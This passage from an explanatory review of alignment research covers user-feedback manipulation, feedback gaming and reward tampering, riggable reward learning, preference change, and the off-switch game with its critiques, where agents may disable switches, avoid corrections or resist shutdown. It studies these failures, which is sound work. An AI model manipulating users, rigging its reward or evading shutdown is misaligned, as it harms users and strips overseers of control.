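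The study is recent, but it used older models, including Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. Two other studies examine manipulation without training models on feedback. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models and found that the most manipulative model on one task was not necessarily the most manipulative on another. The highest rates occurred only when the prompt explicitly permitted manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on decisions about public policy, finance and health. Neither study shows what a current model would learn if its developer trained it on ratings from susceptible users.

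Meta has trained a model on real users' reactions but did not look for this kind of targeting. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a reply from the company's chatbot will receive a heart emoji. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested each version on at least a million prompts. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the share of replies that received one rose 28 percent, from about 0.1 percent, while the helpfulness score fell 16 percent.

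People often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained chatbot said "bye" in 2.8 percent of replies, up from 0.72 percent, and sometimes repeated it when the user was not leaving. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues broke the results down by type of conversation but not by how vulnerable the user was, so they could have missed a pattern affecting 2 percent of people.

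### Gaming feedback and tampering with it

Williams and colleagues call what their models learned "feedback gaming". The models exploited faults in the rules that simulated users followed when judging replies, but did not change the rules. Reward tampering, by contrast, means changing the process that produces the reward. An agent could overwrite the reward in a computer's memory, or change a user's values and therefore what the user approves of.

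Models that learn to game their reward may go on to tamper with it. Eshuijs and colleagues cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models learned easy exploits and then tampered with their reward without having been trained to do so. Williams and colleagues point out that this happened only in very rare cases, after a carefully designed sequence of tasks.

An agent that learns its objective while pursuing it has a further opportunity, which is to steer what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when this is possible. They call everything the agent does and observes a history, $h$. A reward-learning process, $\rho$, takes a complete history and gives a probability for each possible reward function $R$, written $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. If a user skips every run and turns up for every swim, for example,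 the process might give a probability of 0.8 to a reward for swimming. An agent with policy $\pi$ then tries to maximize

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

The history $h$ that the policy produces affects the agent's score in two ways. It determines what the agent achieved, $R(h)$, and which reward function is used to score that achievement, $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The agent can therefore raise its score by doing better or by producing a history that leads to an easier goal.

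A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. In symbols, the average

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy, and this must remain true from any point in the history onwards.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Facts about the world determine the correct reward function, and the agent's actions can only help it discover those facts. If $\mu$ is a possible state of the world, including what people want, there must be a fixed rule $\eta$ such that

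$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu, \eta)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the user wants to lose weight. Asking the user may raise this estimate to 90 percent or lower it to 10 percent, but the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each one is, is still 60 percent. The assistant therefore cannot expect any question to push its belief in a direction it chooses.

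### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker brings a reward of 10 and succeeding as a doctor brings 1, because banking is easier. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother to get the higher reward.

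Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by one point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, accepting a certain loss to get an easier goal, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1. Yet the child does worse in either case, getting 9 instead of 10 if banking is the right career and 0 instead of 1 if medicine is.

The same rule can be harmless if the child has different beliefs about the parents. If the child believes they always agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking either one gives an even chance of each goal. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the goal.

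Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. Either way, the chance that the agent is rewarded for white's victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent earns more by reversing the rule and losing on purpose, since losing is much easier than winning.

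Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where they could ask either parent which career was right, collect money or pick up a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have answered "doctor". The agent learned to ask neither and go straight for the money. Until it asked, it gave the two careers equal weight, so the money was worth $0.5 \times 10$, or 4.9 after the cost of one step. Judged by the correct career, doctor, it earned −0.1. The agent avoided a correction it could predict because the correction would have given it a harder goal.

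A fitness assistant could do something similar by choosing when to ask for a rating. If it asks just after sending a flattering message, and never on the morning after a dawn walk, the user's answers are honest but the outer process still revises the reward in the assistant's favour.

### What the uninfluenceable condition demands

An instruction to maximize the reward that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago is uninfluenceable, as long as the agent follows it properly. If the instruction instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward and put it inside. Armstrong and colleagues fix this by making the instruction refer to the reward that people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but doing so gives it no information about what people would have written.

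This repair works for any reward-learning process, but it makes correction harder. Suppose a user joins a gym on the assistant's advice, discovers a love of weightlifting and drops the goal of running ten kilometres. Without the assistant, the user might never have discovered this and might have kept the original goal. The new preference therefore counts only as evidence of what the user would have wanted without the assistant.

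Designers would also have to decide in advance which facts determine the reward and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while the agent runs will "almost certainly be riggable". People who keep full freedom to revise the goal therefore cannot guarantee that the agent has no influence over the revisions. The researchers leave open whether a nearly unriggable process could be easier to specify and change.

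### Preferences that the AI changes

Besides misreading or misrepresenting what the user wants, an agent can change it, and then it is unclear which of the user's preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant has spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health, her new request may be sincere but still result from the assistant's influence.

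To model such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. A designer then has to choose whose judgment to add up at each step:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \theta = \text{the person's state of mind at the start, now, at the end, ...}$$

They compare eight rules, including these five.

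| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI can gain by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving of it |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds people to goals they have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help anyone develop better preferences |
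| Those of every version of the person | Often the only permitted course is to do nothing |

In another example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first showing scores −100 because Bob dislikes the theories, but it also converts him, so each later showing scores 100. If Bob's preferences at each moment count, converting him brings the total score to zero after two steps and above zero from the third. Counting only his original preferences protects Bob from conversion if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes the theories when he meets the AI, it will keep him believing, and will convert him again if he ever loses interest.

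A two-step horizon would remove the incentive to convert Bob, but a short horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately and reduces their trust later, so only an agent with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight rules either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. Mathematics alone cannot determine which changes are legitimate. The numbers could be the same if Bob's AI were introducing him to a difficult subject that he came to value, but many people would welcome that influence.

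Why a user's preferences changed matters more than which came first, so neither the earlier nor the later ones should always decide whether a correction is right. A user whose knees hurt after three weeks of walking has learned something, so the assistant should follow the later judgment. If the assistant has spent those weeks telling the user that fitness is unimportant, the user's new contentment deserves much less weight. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the assistant said and some idea of how similar people change without the assistant, and a rating contains neither.

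### Influence under the three designs

When a reward model is frozen before training, the policy cannot influence the judgments in it. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say "bye" too often because its reward model overvalued farewells, not because the chatbot had changed anyone's mind during training.

But the model's answers may already have fooled the raters who compared them. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. Paid raters are harder to target individually than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them. This protection weakens when raters hold their own conversations with the model, as they did for Bai and colleagues. Refreshing the reward model may not undo earlier influence. For example, once converted, Bob would tell the developer to keep showing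 him conspiracy theories.

The bilevel loop lets users' feedback change the reward while the agent is running, so it is almost certainly riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' standard. An agent that earns credit only under the current reward function gains nothing by steering the next revision, but the outer process can still favour manipulation, as it did with the flattering fitness plan. Designers would have to remove this influence deliberately. They could ask people who never talk to the assistant to judge its work, but those people would not know that the user's knees hurt. They could also hide users' personal details from the assistant, but its advice would be less personal, and the conversation can still reveal who is susceptible.

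An assistance game has the uninfluenceable form from the outset, because the user's goal is a fact about the world. In this game, the child would understand that asking the mother does not make banking the right career. But this protects against flattery only if the assistant correctly models how people express their goals. If it treats every high rating as proof that it has served the user's goal, it will learn that the user wants flattery.

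The standard game also assumes that the human's goal stays the same. If Alice changes her mind, the assistant can only treat her request for fast food as new evidence about what she wanted all along. A designer who allows the goal to change must again decide which version of Alice the assistant should serve. If the assistant pursues whatever she wants at each moment, it has the same incentive as Bob's AI to change what she wants.

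## The off-switch game: when uncertainty makes an agent accept correction

An agent in an assistance game has to find out what the human wants, so it can learn from the human's objections. Whether it will also let the human switch it off depends on how uncertain it still is about what the human wants and how well the human judges its plans. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the conditions using a game in which the agent has only three moves.

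### The assistance game in full

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an assistance game by the list

$$M = \langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the fitness example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | The user's health and training so far |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | The actions open to the human and to the agent | Swimming or objecting; proposing a plan or asking a question |
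| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | The probability of each next state | How a week of training changes the user's health |
| $\Theta$ | The possible goal parameters $\theta$ | Losing weight, running ten kilometres |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The reward, which both players share | Progress towards the user's actual goal |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | The starting probabilities, which both players know | How common each goal is among users |
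| $\gamma$ | The discount on later rewards | How much next year counts against next week |

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and goal, and only the human sees the goal. At each step both players observe the state and choose an action, and each then sees what the other did. The agent doesn't see the reward, and it doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it infers that the human wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get the human coffee, but it doesn't want any for itself.

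Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible even if the agent tracks only the current state and its probability for each $\theta$. A correction therefore has an effect only if it changes those probabilities.

Because the players share a reward, the human also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. The human can make two items in total, and then the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the human did that here, the robot would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those two items are worth only 1, but the robot can infer that the human is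 nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

### Act, wait or switch off

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) reduces the assistance game to one decision. The agent is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can bypass the human and act at once, which is worth $U$, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off.

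A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when $U$ is negative, so waiting yields $\max(U, 0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0. Averaging over the agent's uncertainty gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the agent's best alternative. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative. This follows from the general result that free information cannot hurt a decision-maker. Here, the information comes from the human's choice whether to switch the agent off.

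Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. Waiting for the human to decide has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$, because the human switches the agent off when the action would be harmful. The agent's expected gain from leaving its off switch enabled is therefore 4.

The result depends on the agent seeing a press of the switch as a sign that it may be wrong. An agent that takes its reward as given has no reason to see it that way, and treats a press much like a random interruption. If something unrelated to $U$ stops the action half the time, waiting is worth $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, less than the 4 it expects if it disables the switch, so it does better to disable it.

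### How reliable the human has to be

Now let the human make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20\,e = 8 - 12e.$$

This beats acting, which is worth 4, only if $e$ is below one third. As the agent becomes more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting wins |
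|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Beyond the limit, a press of the off switch no longer changes what the agent prefers to do. If the agent is 80 percent confident that the action is good and the human errs 10 percent of the time, a press lowers that probability to 31 percent, and the agent prefers to stop. If the agent starts at 99 percent, the same press leaves the probability at 92 percent. The agent would attribute the press to human error and prefer to have acted without waiting. An agent that is certain the action is good waits only if the human never errs.

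Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Adults make fewer mistakes and tend to make them when little is at stake. The researchers model this by letting the human allow the action with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. With $\beta = 10$, the human wrongly stops the good action 27 percent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 5.4, still more than the 4 from acting immediately.

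If the agent's probabilities for $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, and $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the value of the action. The second term is the expected loss if the human overruled the agent at random.

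In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent served people best when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Keeping it more unsure than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that using the human's attention doesn't reduce utility, and Freedman and Gleave have shown that its main results need this assumption. At 80 percent confidence, the agent would accept a delay that reduced utility by up to 4 in order to consult a perfect judge. At 99 percent, it would accept a reduction of only 0.2.

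### Deference fades as the agent learns

An agent that watches people's decisions becomes more confident, so it moves down the table. Suppose it faces the same kind of action twice, with a human who errs 10 percent of the time. The first time, waiting is worth 6.8 and acting 4, so the agent waits, and the human approves. That approval raises the odds that such actions are good from 4:1 to 36:1, a probability of 97 percent. Acting is now worth 9.2 and waiting 8.7, so the second time the agent goes ahead without asking.

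Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this over a long series of orders. At each step a simulated human ordered one of ten actions, and the robot either obeyed or chose another. The value of an action depended on ten features, with weights that only the human knew. The robot estimated the weights from past orders and took the action with the highest estimated value. As it learned, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

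If the robot's model of the human is correct, this decline benefits the human. Milli and colleagues prove that, unless people always give the best order, a robot that makes the best use of the information in their orders gets them better results on average than one that obeys blindly. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

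Russell, who also worked on this study, uses the same reasoning to defend assistance games. People lose something when they overrule a well-informed agent, just as they do when they ignore a good doctor. If the agent is 99 percent confident and the human errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9.7, so a rule that the agent must always wait would leave the human 0.8 worse off per decision. This assumes that the agent's confidence is justified, but an agent with an unjustified confidence of 99 percent would also act without waiting.

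### When the true goal is missing from the agent's beliefs

Carey (2017) built a game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* to show the effect of a single programming error. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the agent calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

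The faulty agent is just as unsure about $\theta$ as a working one, but its uncertainty doesn't affect its choice. By its formula the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. If the human then orders it to shut down, it continues, because it values shutdown at 0. The fault and the harmful value of $\theta$ coincide 5 percent of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. That loss outweighs everything the agent can gain in the other cases, so people would do better never to switch it on.

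The theorem about waiting does not apply here because it assumes the agent has the right probabilities for $U$. The faulty agent assigns zero probability to the human being right to stop it, so it can only interpret the order as a mistake.

Carey then hard-coded the agent to obey shutdown orders. The human could now recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it did anything else, which earned 0.9 on average. But if the faulty agent could take a route that gave the human no chance to order a shutdown, it did, and the loss came back. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down made the working version shut down as well. Compensating it for exactly what it expected to lose by shutting down worked if the detour was slightly worse for the agent than the normal route, and failed if the detour was slightly better. Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that has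 verifiable code and works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and an agent with no incentive to remove that module.

Milli and colleagues found a similar danger in their simulations. A robot whose model left out some features that people cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. An extra feature lets the robot explain a surprising order by a preference it has not yet learned, while a robot that is missing a feature has to treat the order as an error. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

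They also propose a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks how many of them its model would have led it to follow if each order had been the only evidence. If the number is low, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Carey points out that the test can fail if the robot's beliefs about the world are also wrong. If the robot cannot tell a good action from a similar bad one, it will treat them as the same action when the human orders the good one, conclude that its model fits every order, and then perform the bad one.

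A person may be unable to correct an agent in time even if its list of possible goals is complete. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape could take one at the side or on top. Suppose the robot assumes the person places blocks as if building alone. It then expects a side block every time if the person wants the first shape, and half the time if they want the other, so seeing a side block only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot was already more than two-thirds confident in the other shape, it still favors that shape and completes it. Placing the block on top wouldn't help the person either, because it would strengthen the robot's belief in the wrong shape.

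The person can correct a robot that expects to be taught. Such a robot reasons that somebody who wanted the other shape would have shown this by putting the block on top, so it can identify the intended shape from a block placed on the side, whatever it believed before. The method works for a class of games in which each goal has an action that can identify it. Earlier researchers worried that a block placed absent-mindedly could mislead such a sensitive robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more readily to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

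### The problem of fully updated deference

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), among them its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, think that uncertainty about its goal won't keep an agent open to correction, even if nobody makes a programming error. The article *updated deference* explains why. An agent that doesn't know its ideal goal may prefer shutdown to guessing, because the people who shut it down know the goal better. But it can also stay on, learn the goal by observing people, and then pursue it without them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. An agent that foresees this will protect itself from shutdown now.

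Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed the same gap. In their game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about $U$. They wrote that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists the agent's sources of information as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

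In the worked example, suppose the agent thinks it could disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and fall back on another plan worth 5 if it isn't. It would value this at $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$, compared with 8 for waiting. If the agent is right about the other plan, the human gains as well. If that plan is really worth −20, the human's expected value is 4, and nobody can switch the agent off.

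In an exchange with Yudkowsky that *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports, Russell replied that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the agent should announce it and wait for permission, as with any other action. The agent might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it watches. It would lack a reason to ask only if observing were absolutely certain to be harmless, and in that case nobody would need to object.

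The two-line proof supports this reply because it holds for any plan. A rational human who knew that the other plan was worth 5 would leave the agent running, so announcing the whole plan would also be worth 9. An agent gains by disabling its switch only if it expects the human to stop it wrongly. This leaves open whether it could expect this when the human would be right to stop it.

Russell thinks this is unlikely if the agent starts with a broad prior, meaning initial probabilities that give some weight to every goal people might have. In his view, MIRI's example of an agent that ends up certain of a terrible goal works only because its prior ruled out all the acceptable ones. A broad prior could also help by leaving room for serious harm, which makes even a confident agent more willing to wait. In the table, an agent with 99 percent confidence tolerated a human error rate of 2 percent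 when the bad outcome was −20. If it allows that the bad outcome might be −200, acting is worth 7.9 and waiting $9.9 - 11.9e$, so it waits for any human who errs less than 17 percent of the time.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops asking once more information is no longer worth what it gives up to get it, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that, for any prior people currently know how to write, this average will be so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. Making the agent unable to learn from people would not help, because it would then have no reason to defer to them.

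Russell also argued that a small error would be tolerable. If the agent's final goal gave people 99.9 percent of what the true goal would, they would probably still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts. That is true by definition, because Russell measures the error by its result. It is less clear whether a goal that looks nearly right also gives nearly the right result. In the gold-model experiments, the proxies agreed with their labels well enough at first and diverged from the gold model only when policies optimized hard against them.

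If the agent's prior is broad enough to include the true goal, its loss of deference would be harmless, and Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler to write than the values themselves. But such an agent would be safe because it had learned the right goal. If the prior is wrong, nothing in the game makes the agent let people fix that prior. Carey doubts that designers could cover everything that might matter, since reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable and any shortcut could leave something out.

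### What the agent knows and the human does not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and keeps the others, including that the human is perfectly rational. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

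| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails safely) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 weighs a gain of 3 against a loss of 5 and says no, while a user with version 2.0 says yes. The average payoff is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user then knows that a request for permission means modern code and can answer correctly. The average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$, the best the pair can achieve without talking. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it and the user want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

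An assistant that can tell the user which code it has does not need to do this. It can wait every time, and the user will approve the two good combinations and reject the other two, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can always defer without lowering the payoff if the human knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can pass it all on. If instead the agent knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

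Between these extremes, giving the human more information can reduce deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant waits with both types of code when the user can see only the first digit of the version. When the user can see the full number, the best assistant runs one type without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. The extra information allows a better division of labour, which happens to involve less waiting. Letting the assistant send slightly more detailed messages can have the same effect. In one construction, allowing one additional message makes an assistant that always waited hardly ever wait.

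These assistants avoid shutdown because this serves the user, at least by the payoffs in the table. Garber and colleagues warn that payoffs may not capture everything people want, and someone might well prefer to keep control of their computer even if that is less efficient. They also leave open how often such situations arise in practice. But a capable agent will usually know a lot that its user doesn't, and it can't always explain all of it in the time available.

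### Stopping when it should and stopping when told

An agent can shut down whenever shutdown is best for the human and still not be under the human's control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate this with a chatbot that some users value and others would be better off without. The chatbot could manipulate users into giving the wrong instruction, work out what they really want, and do the opposite of what they say. It would then always shut down when it should. But if a user simply wants the chatbot to obey, this policy scores −1, while shutting down would score 0.

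Carey and Everitt prove that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold: the agent has worked out the human's values, it controls whether it shuts down, the human never asks for shutdown needlessly, and the agent knows everything the human has observed apart from those values. They note that these conditions hold only in restricted circumstances. The last condition reverses the difficulty in the file example, since here the agent is the one that must not miss anything.

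Carey and Everitt set a stricter standard for real control. The agent must obey every shutdown request and make sure the human is informed well enough to make one whenever shutdown is needed. It must also keep things arranged so that stopping it does no harm, because otherwise it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. An algorithm that enforced all of this directly would have to know what people value, but the off switch is meant to protect people when the agent is wrong about their values. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or penalizing actions with large or irreversible effects.

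### People who may not have a utility function

Every version of the game assumes that some $\theta$ correctly describes what the human wants. Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. An assistance game can represent only the first kind of uncertainty. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no true $\theta$, so no prior can include it, however broad.

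The difference would matter at the off switch. Suppose a fitness assistant offers to reorganize a user's evenings around training, at the expense of time with the user's children. The user cannot say which is better. The two aren't equally good, because making the training slightly more effective doesn't settle the choice. In the model of an erratic human, someone who is as likely to allow an action as to stop it must think its value is close to zero. An assistant using that model would conclude from the user's hesitation that little is at stake and that it need not ask again, even though this is one of the user's more important choices of the year.

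Spizzirri still regards Russell's framework as an improvement on inferring one reward function and pursuing it, because it keeps the agent open to correction about the values it can represent. Some researchers have tried to extend the framework. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game and argues that the agent needs incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty, so that it can leave some options unranked. Spizzirri objects to proposals of this kind because the agent must eventually act. It then has to weigh the options after all, choose arbitrarily or ask the human, and people don't have time to be asked about every such choice.

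Other researchers have proposed agents whose deference does not depend on uncertainty about the goal. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi has proposed an agent that has several objectives in strict order of priority and provably meets a set of criteria for accepting correction. *The Veto Variable* describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Neither agent would become less willing to stop as it learned more about its user, but designers would have to build in the priorities or the indifference correctly, and training might not preserve them.

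## The Minecraft building assistant: an assistance game solved at scale

The agent in the off-switch game makes one decision, but a useful assistant makes thousands while still working out the goal. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that the main strength of assistance games is combining learning the goal with acting on it. Rohin Shah, the lead author, explained on the podcast TalkRL that a reward-learning system has one module that finds out what the human wants and another that does it, while in an assistance game a single policy does both.

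One of the paper's kitchen examples shows what this adds. A robot has to bake a pie for someone who is out and can't be asked which filling she wants. A reward-learning robot can wait for her answer before it starts, or bake the pie she most likely wants based on what it has learned. An assistance-game robot makes the dough, because every pie needs it, and asks about the filling when she gets back. It can do this because its planning takes into account that it can learn more later. The acting module of a reward-learning system treats the learned reward as final, so it gains nothing by keeping the other fillings possible. An agent that starts with steps useful for every goal also wastes less work when somebody corrects it.

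Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues describe earlier ones with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Their own game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

### A house the assistant cannot see

In the game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. The person sees the plan of the house as a transparent overlay, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Each player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. The plans came from houses that people had built in an earlier study, and the researchers held some out for testing.

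The reward measures progress towards the plan $\theta$. If $d(s,\theta)$ is the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn the current state $s$ into the finished house, and $s'$ is the state after both players have acted, the reward is

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta).$$

Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or break and -1 for each wrong one, no matter which player did it.

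### Why PPO learned to build almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. Without the plan, the first version built none of the house, and its simulated human partner still needed about 200 actions.

The reward explains much of this. If an assistant places a block that has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. An untrained assistant is rarely that sure of anything, so most of its blocks bring penalties, and the clearest early lesson is to stop building. The reward is also very noisy, because it depends on the partner's moves as well as the assistant's, a sensible guess sometimes turns out wrong, and a session can last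 1,500 steps. PPO had to use this single number to learn both how to predict the house and how to act on the prediction.

The best of many PPO variants built 7 percent of the house. It had an extra training signal for placing correct blocks, and it earned reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous. When the players share a reward, a block is worth the same whoever places it. If only the assistant's blocks count, each correct block the person places leaves one fewer for the assistant to earn reward from, so it has an incentive to get in the person's way. A developer might make this change just to speed up training, without noticing that the assistant no longer benefits from the person's actions.

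### Prediction and search

AssistanceZero separates making predictions from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which looks ahead in chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves. To do this, AlphaZero needs to know what state each move leads to and what reward it brings. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden plan, so the assistant has to predict both. Its neural network takes the whole history of the session as input and has four outputs, called heads.

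| Head | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which action the assistant should take | The actions the search preferred |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward that actually followed |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each position | The true plan |
| Human action | What the person will do next | What the simulated person did |

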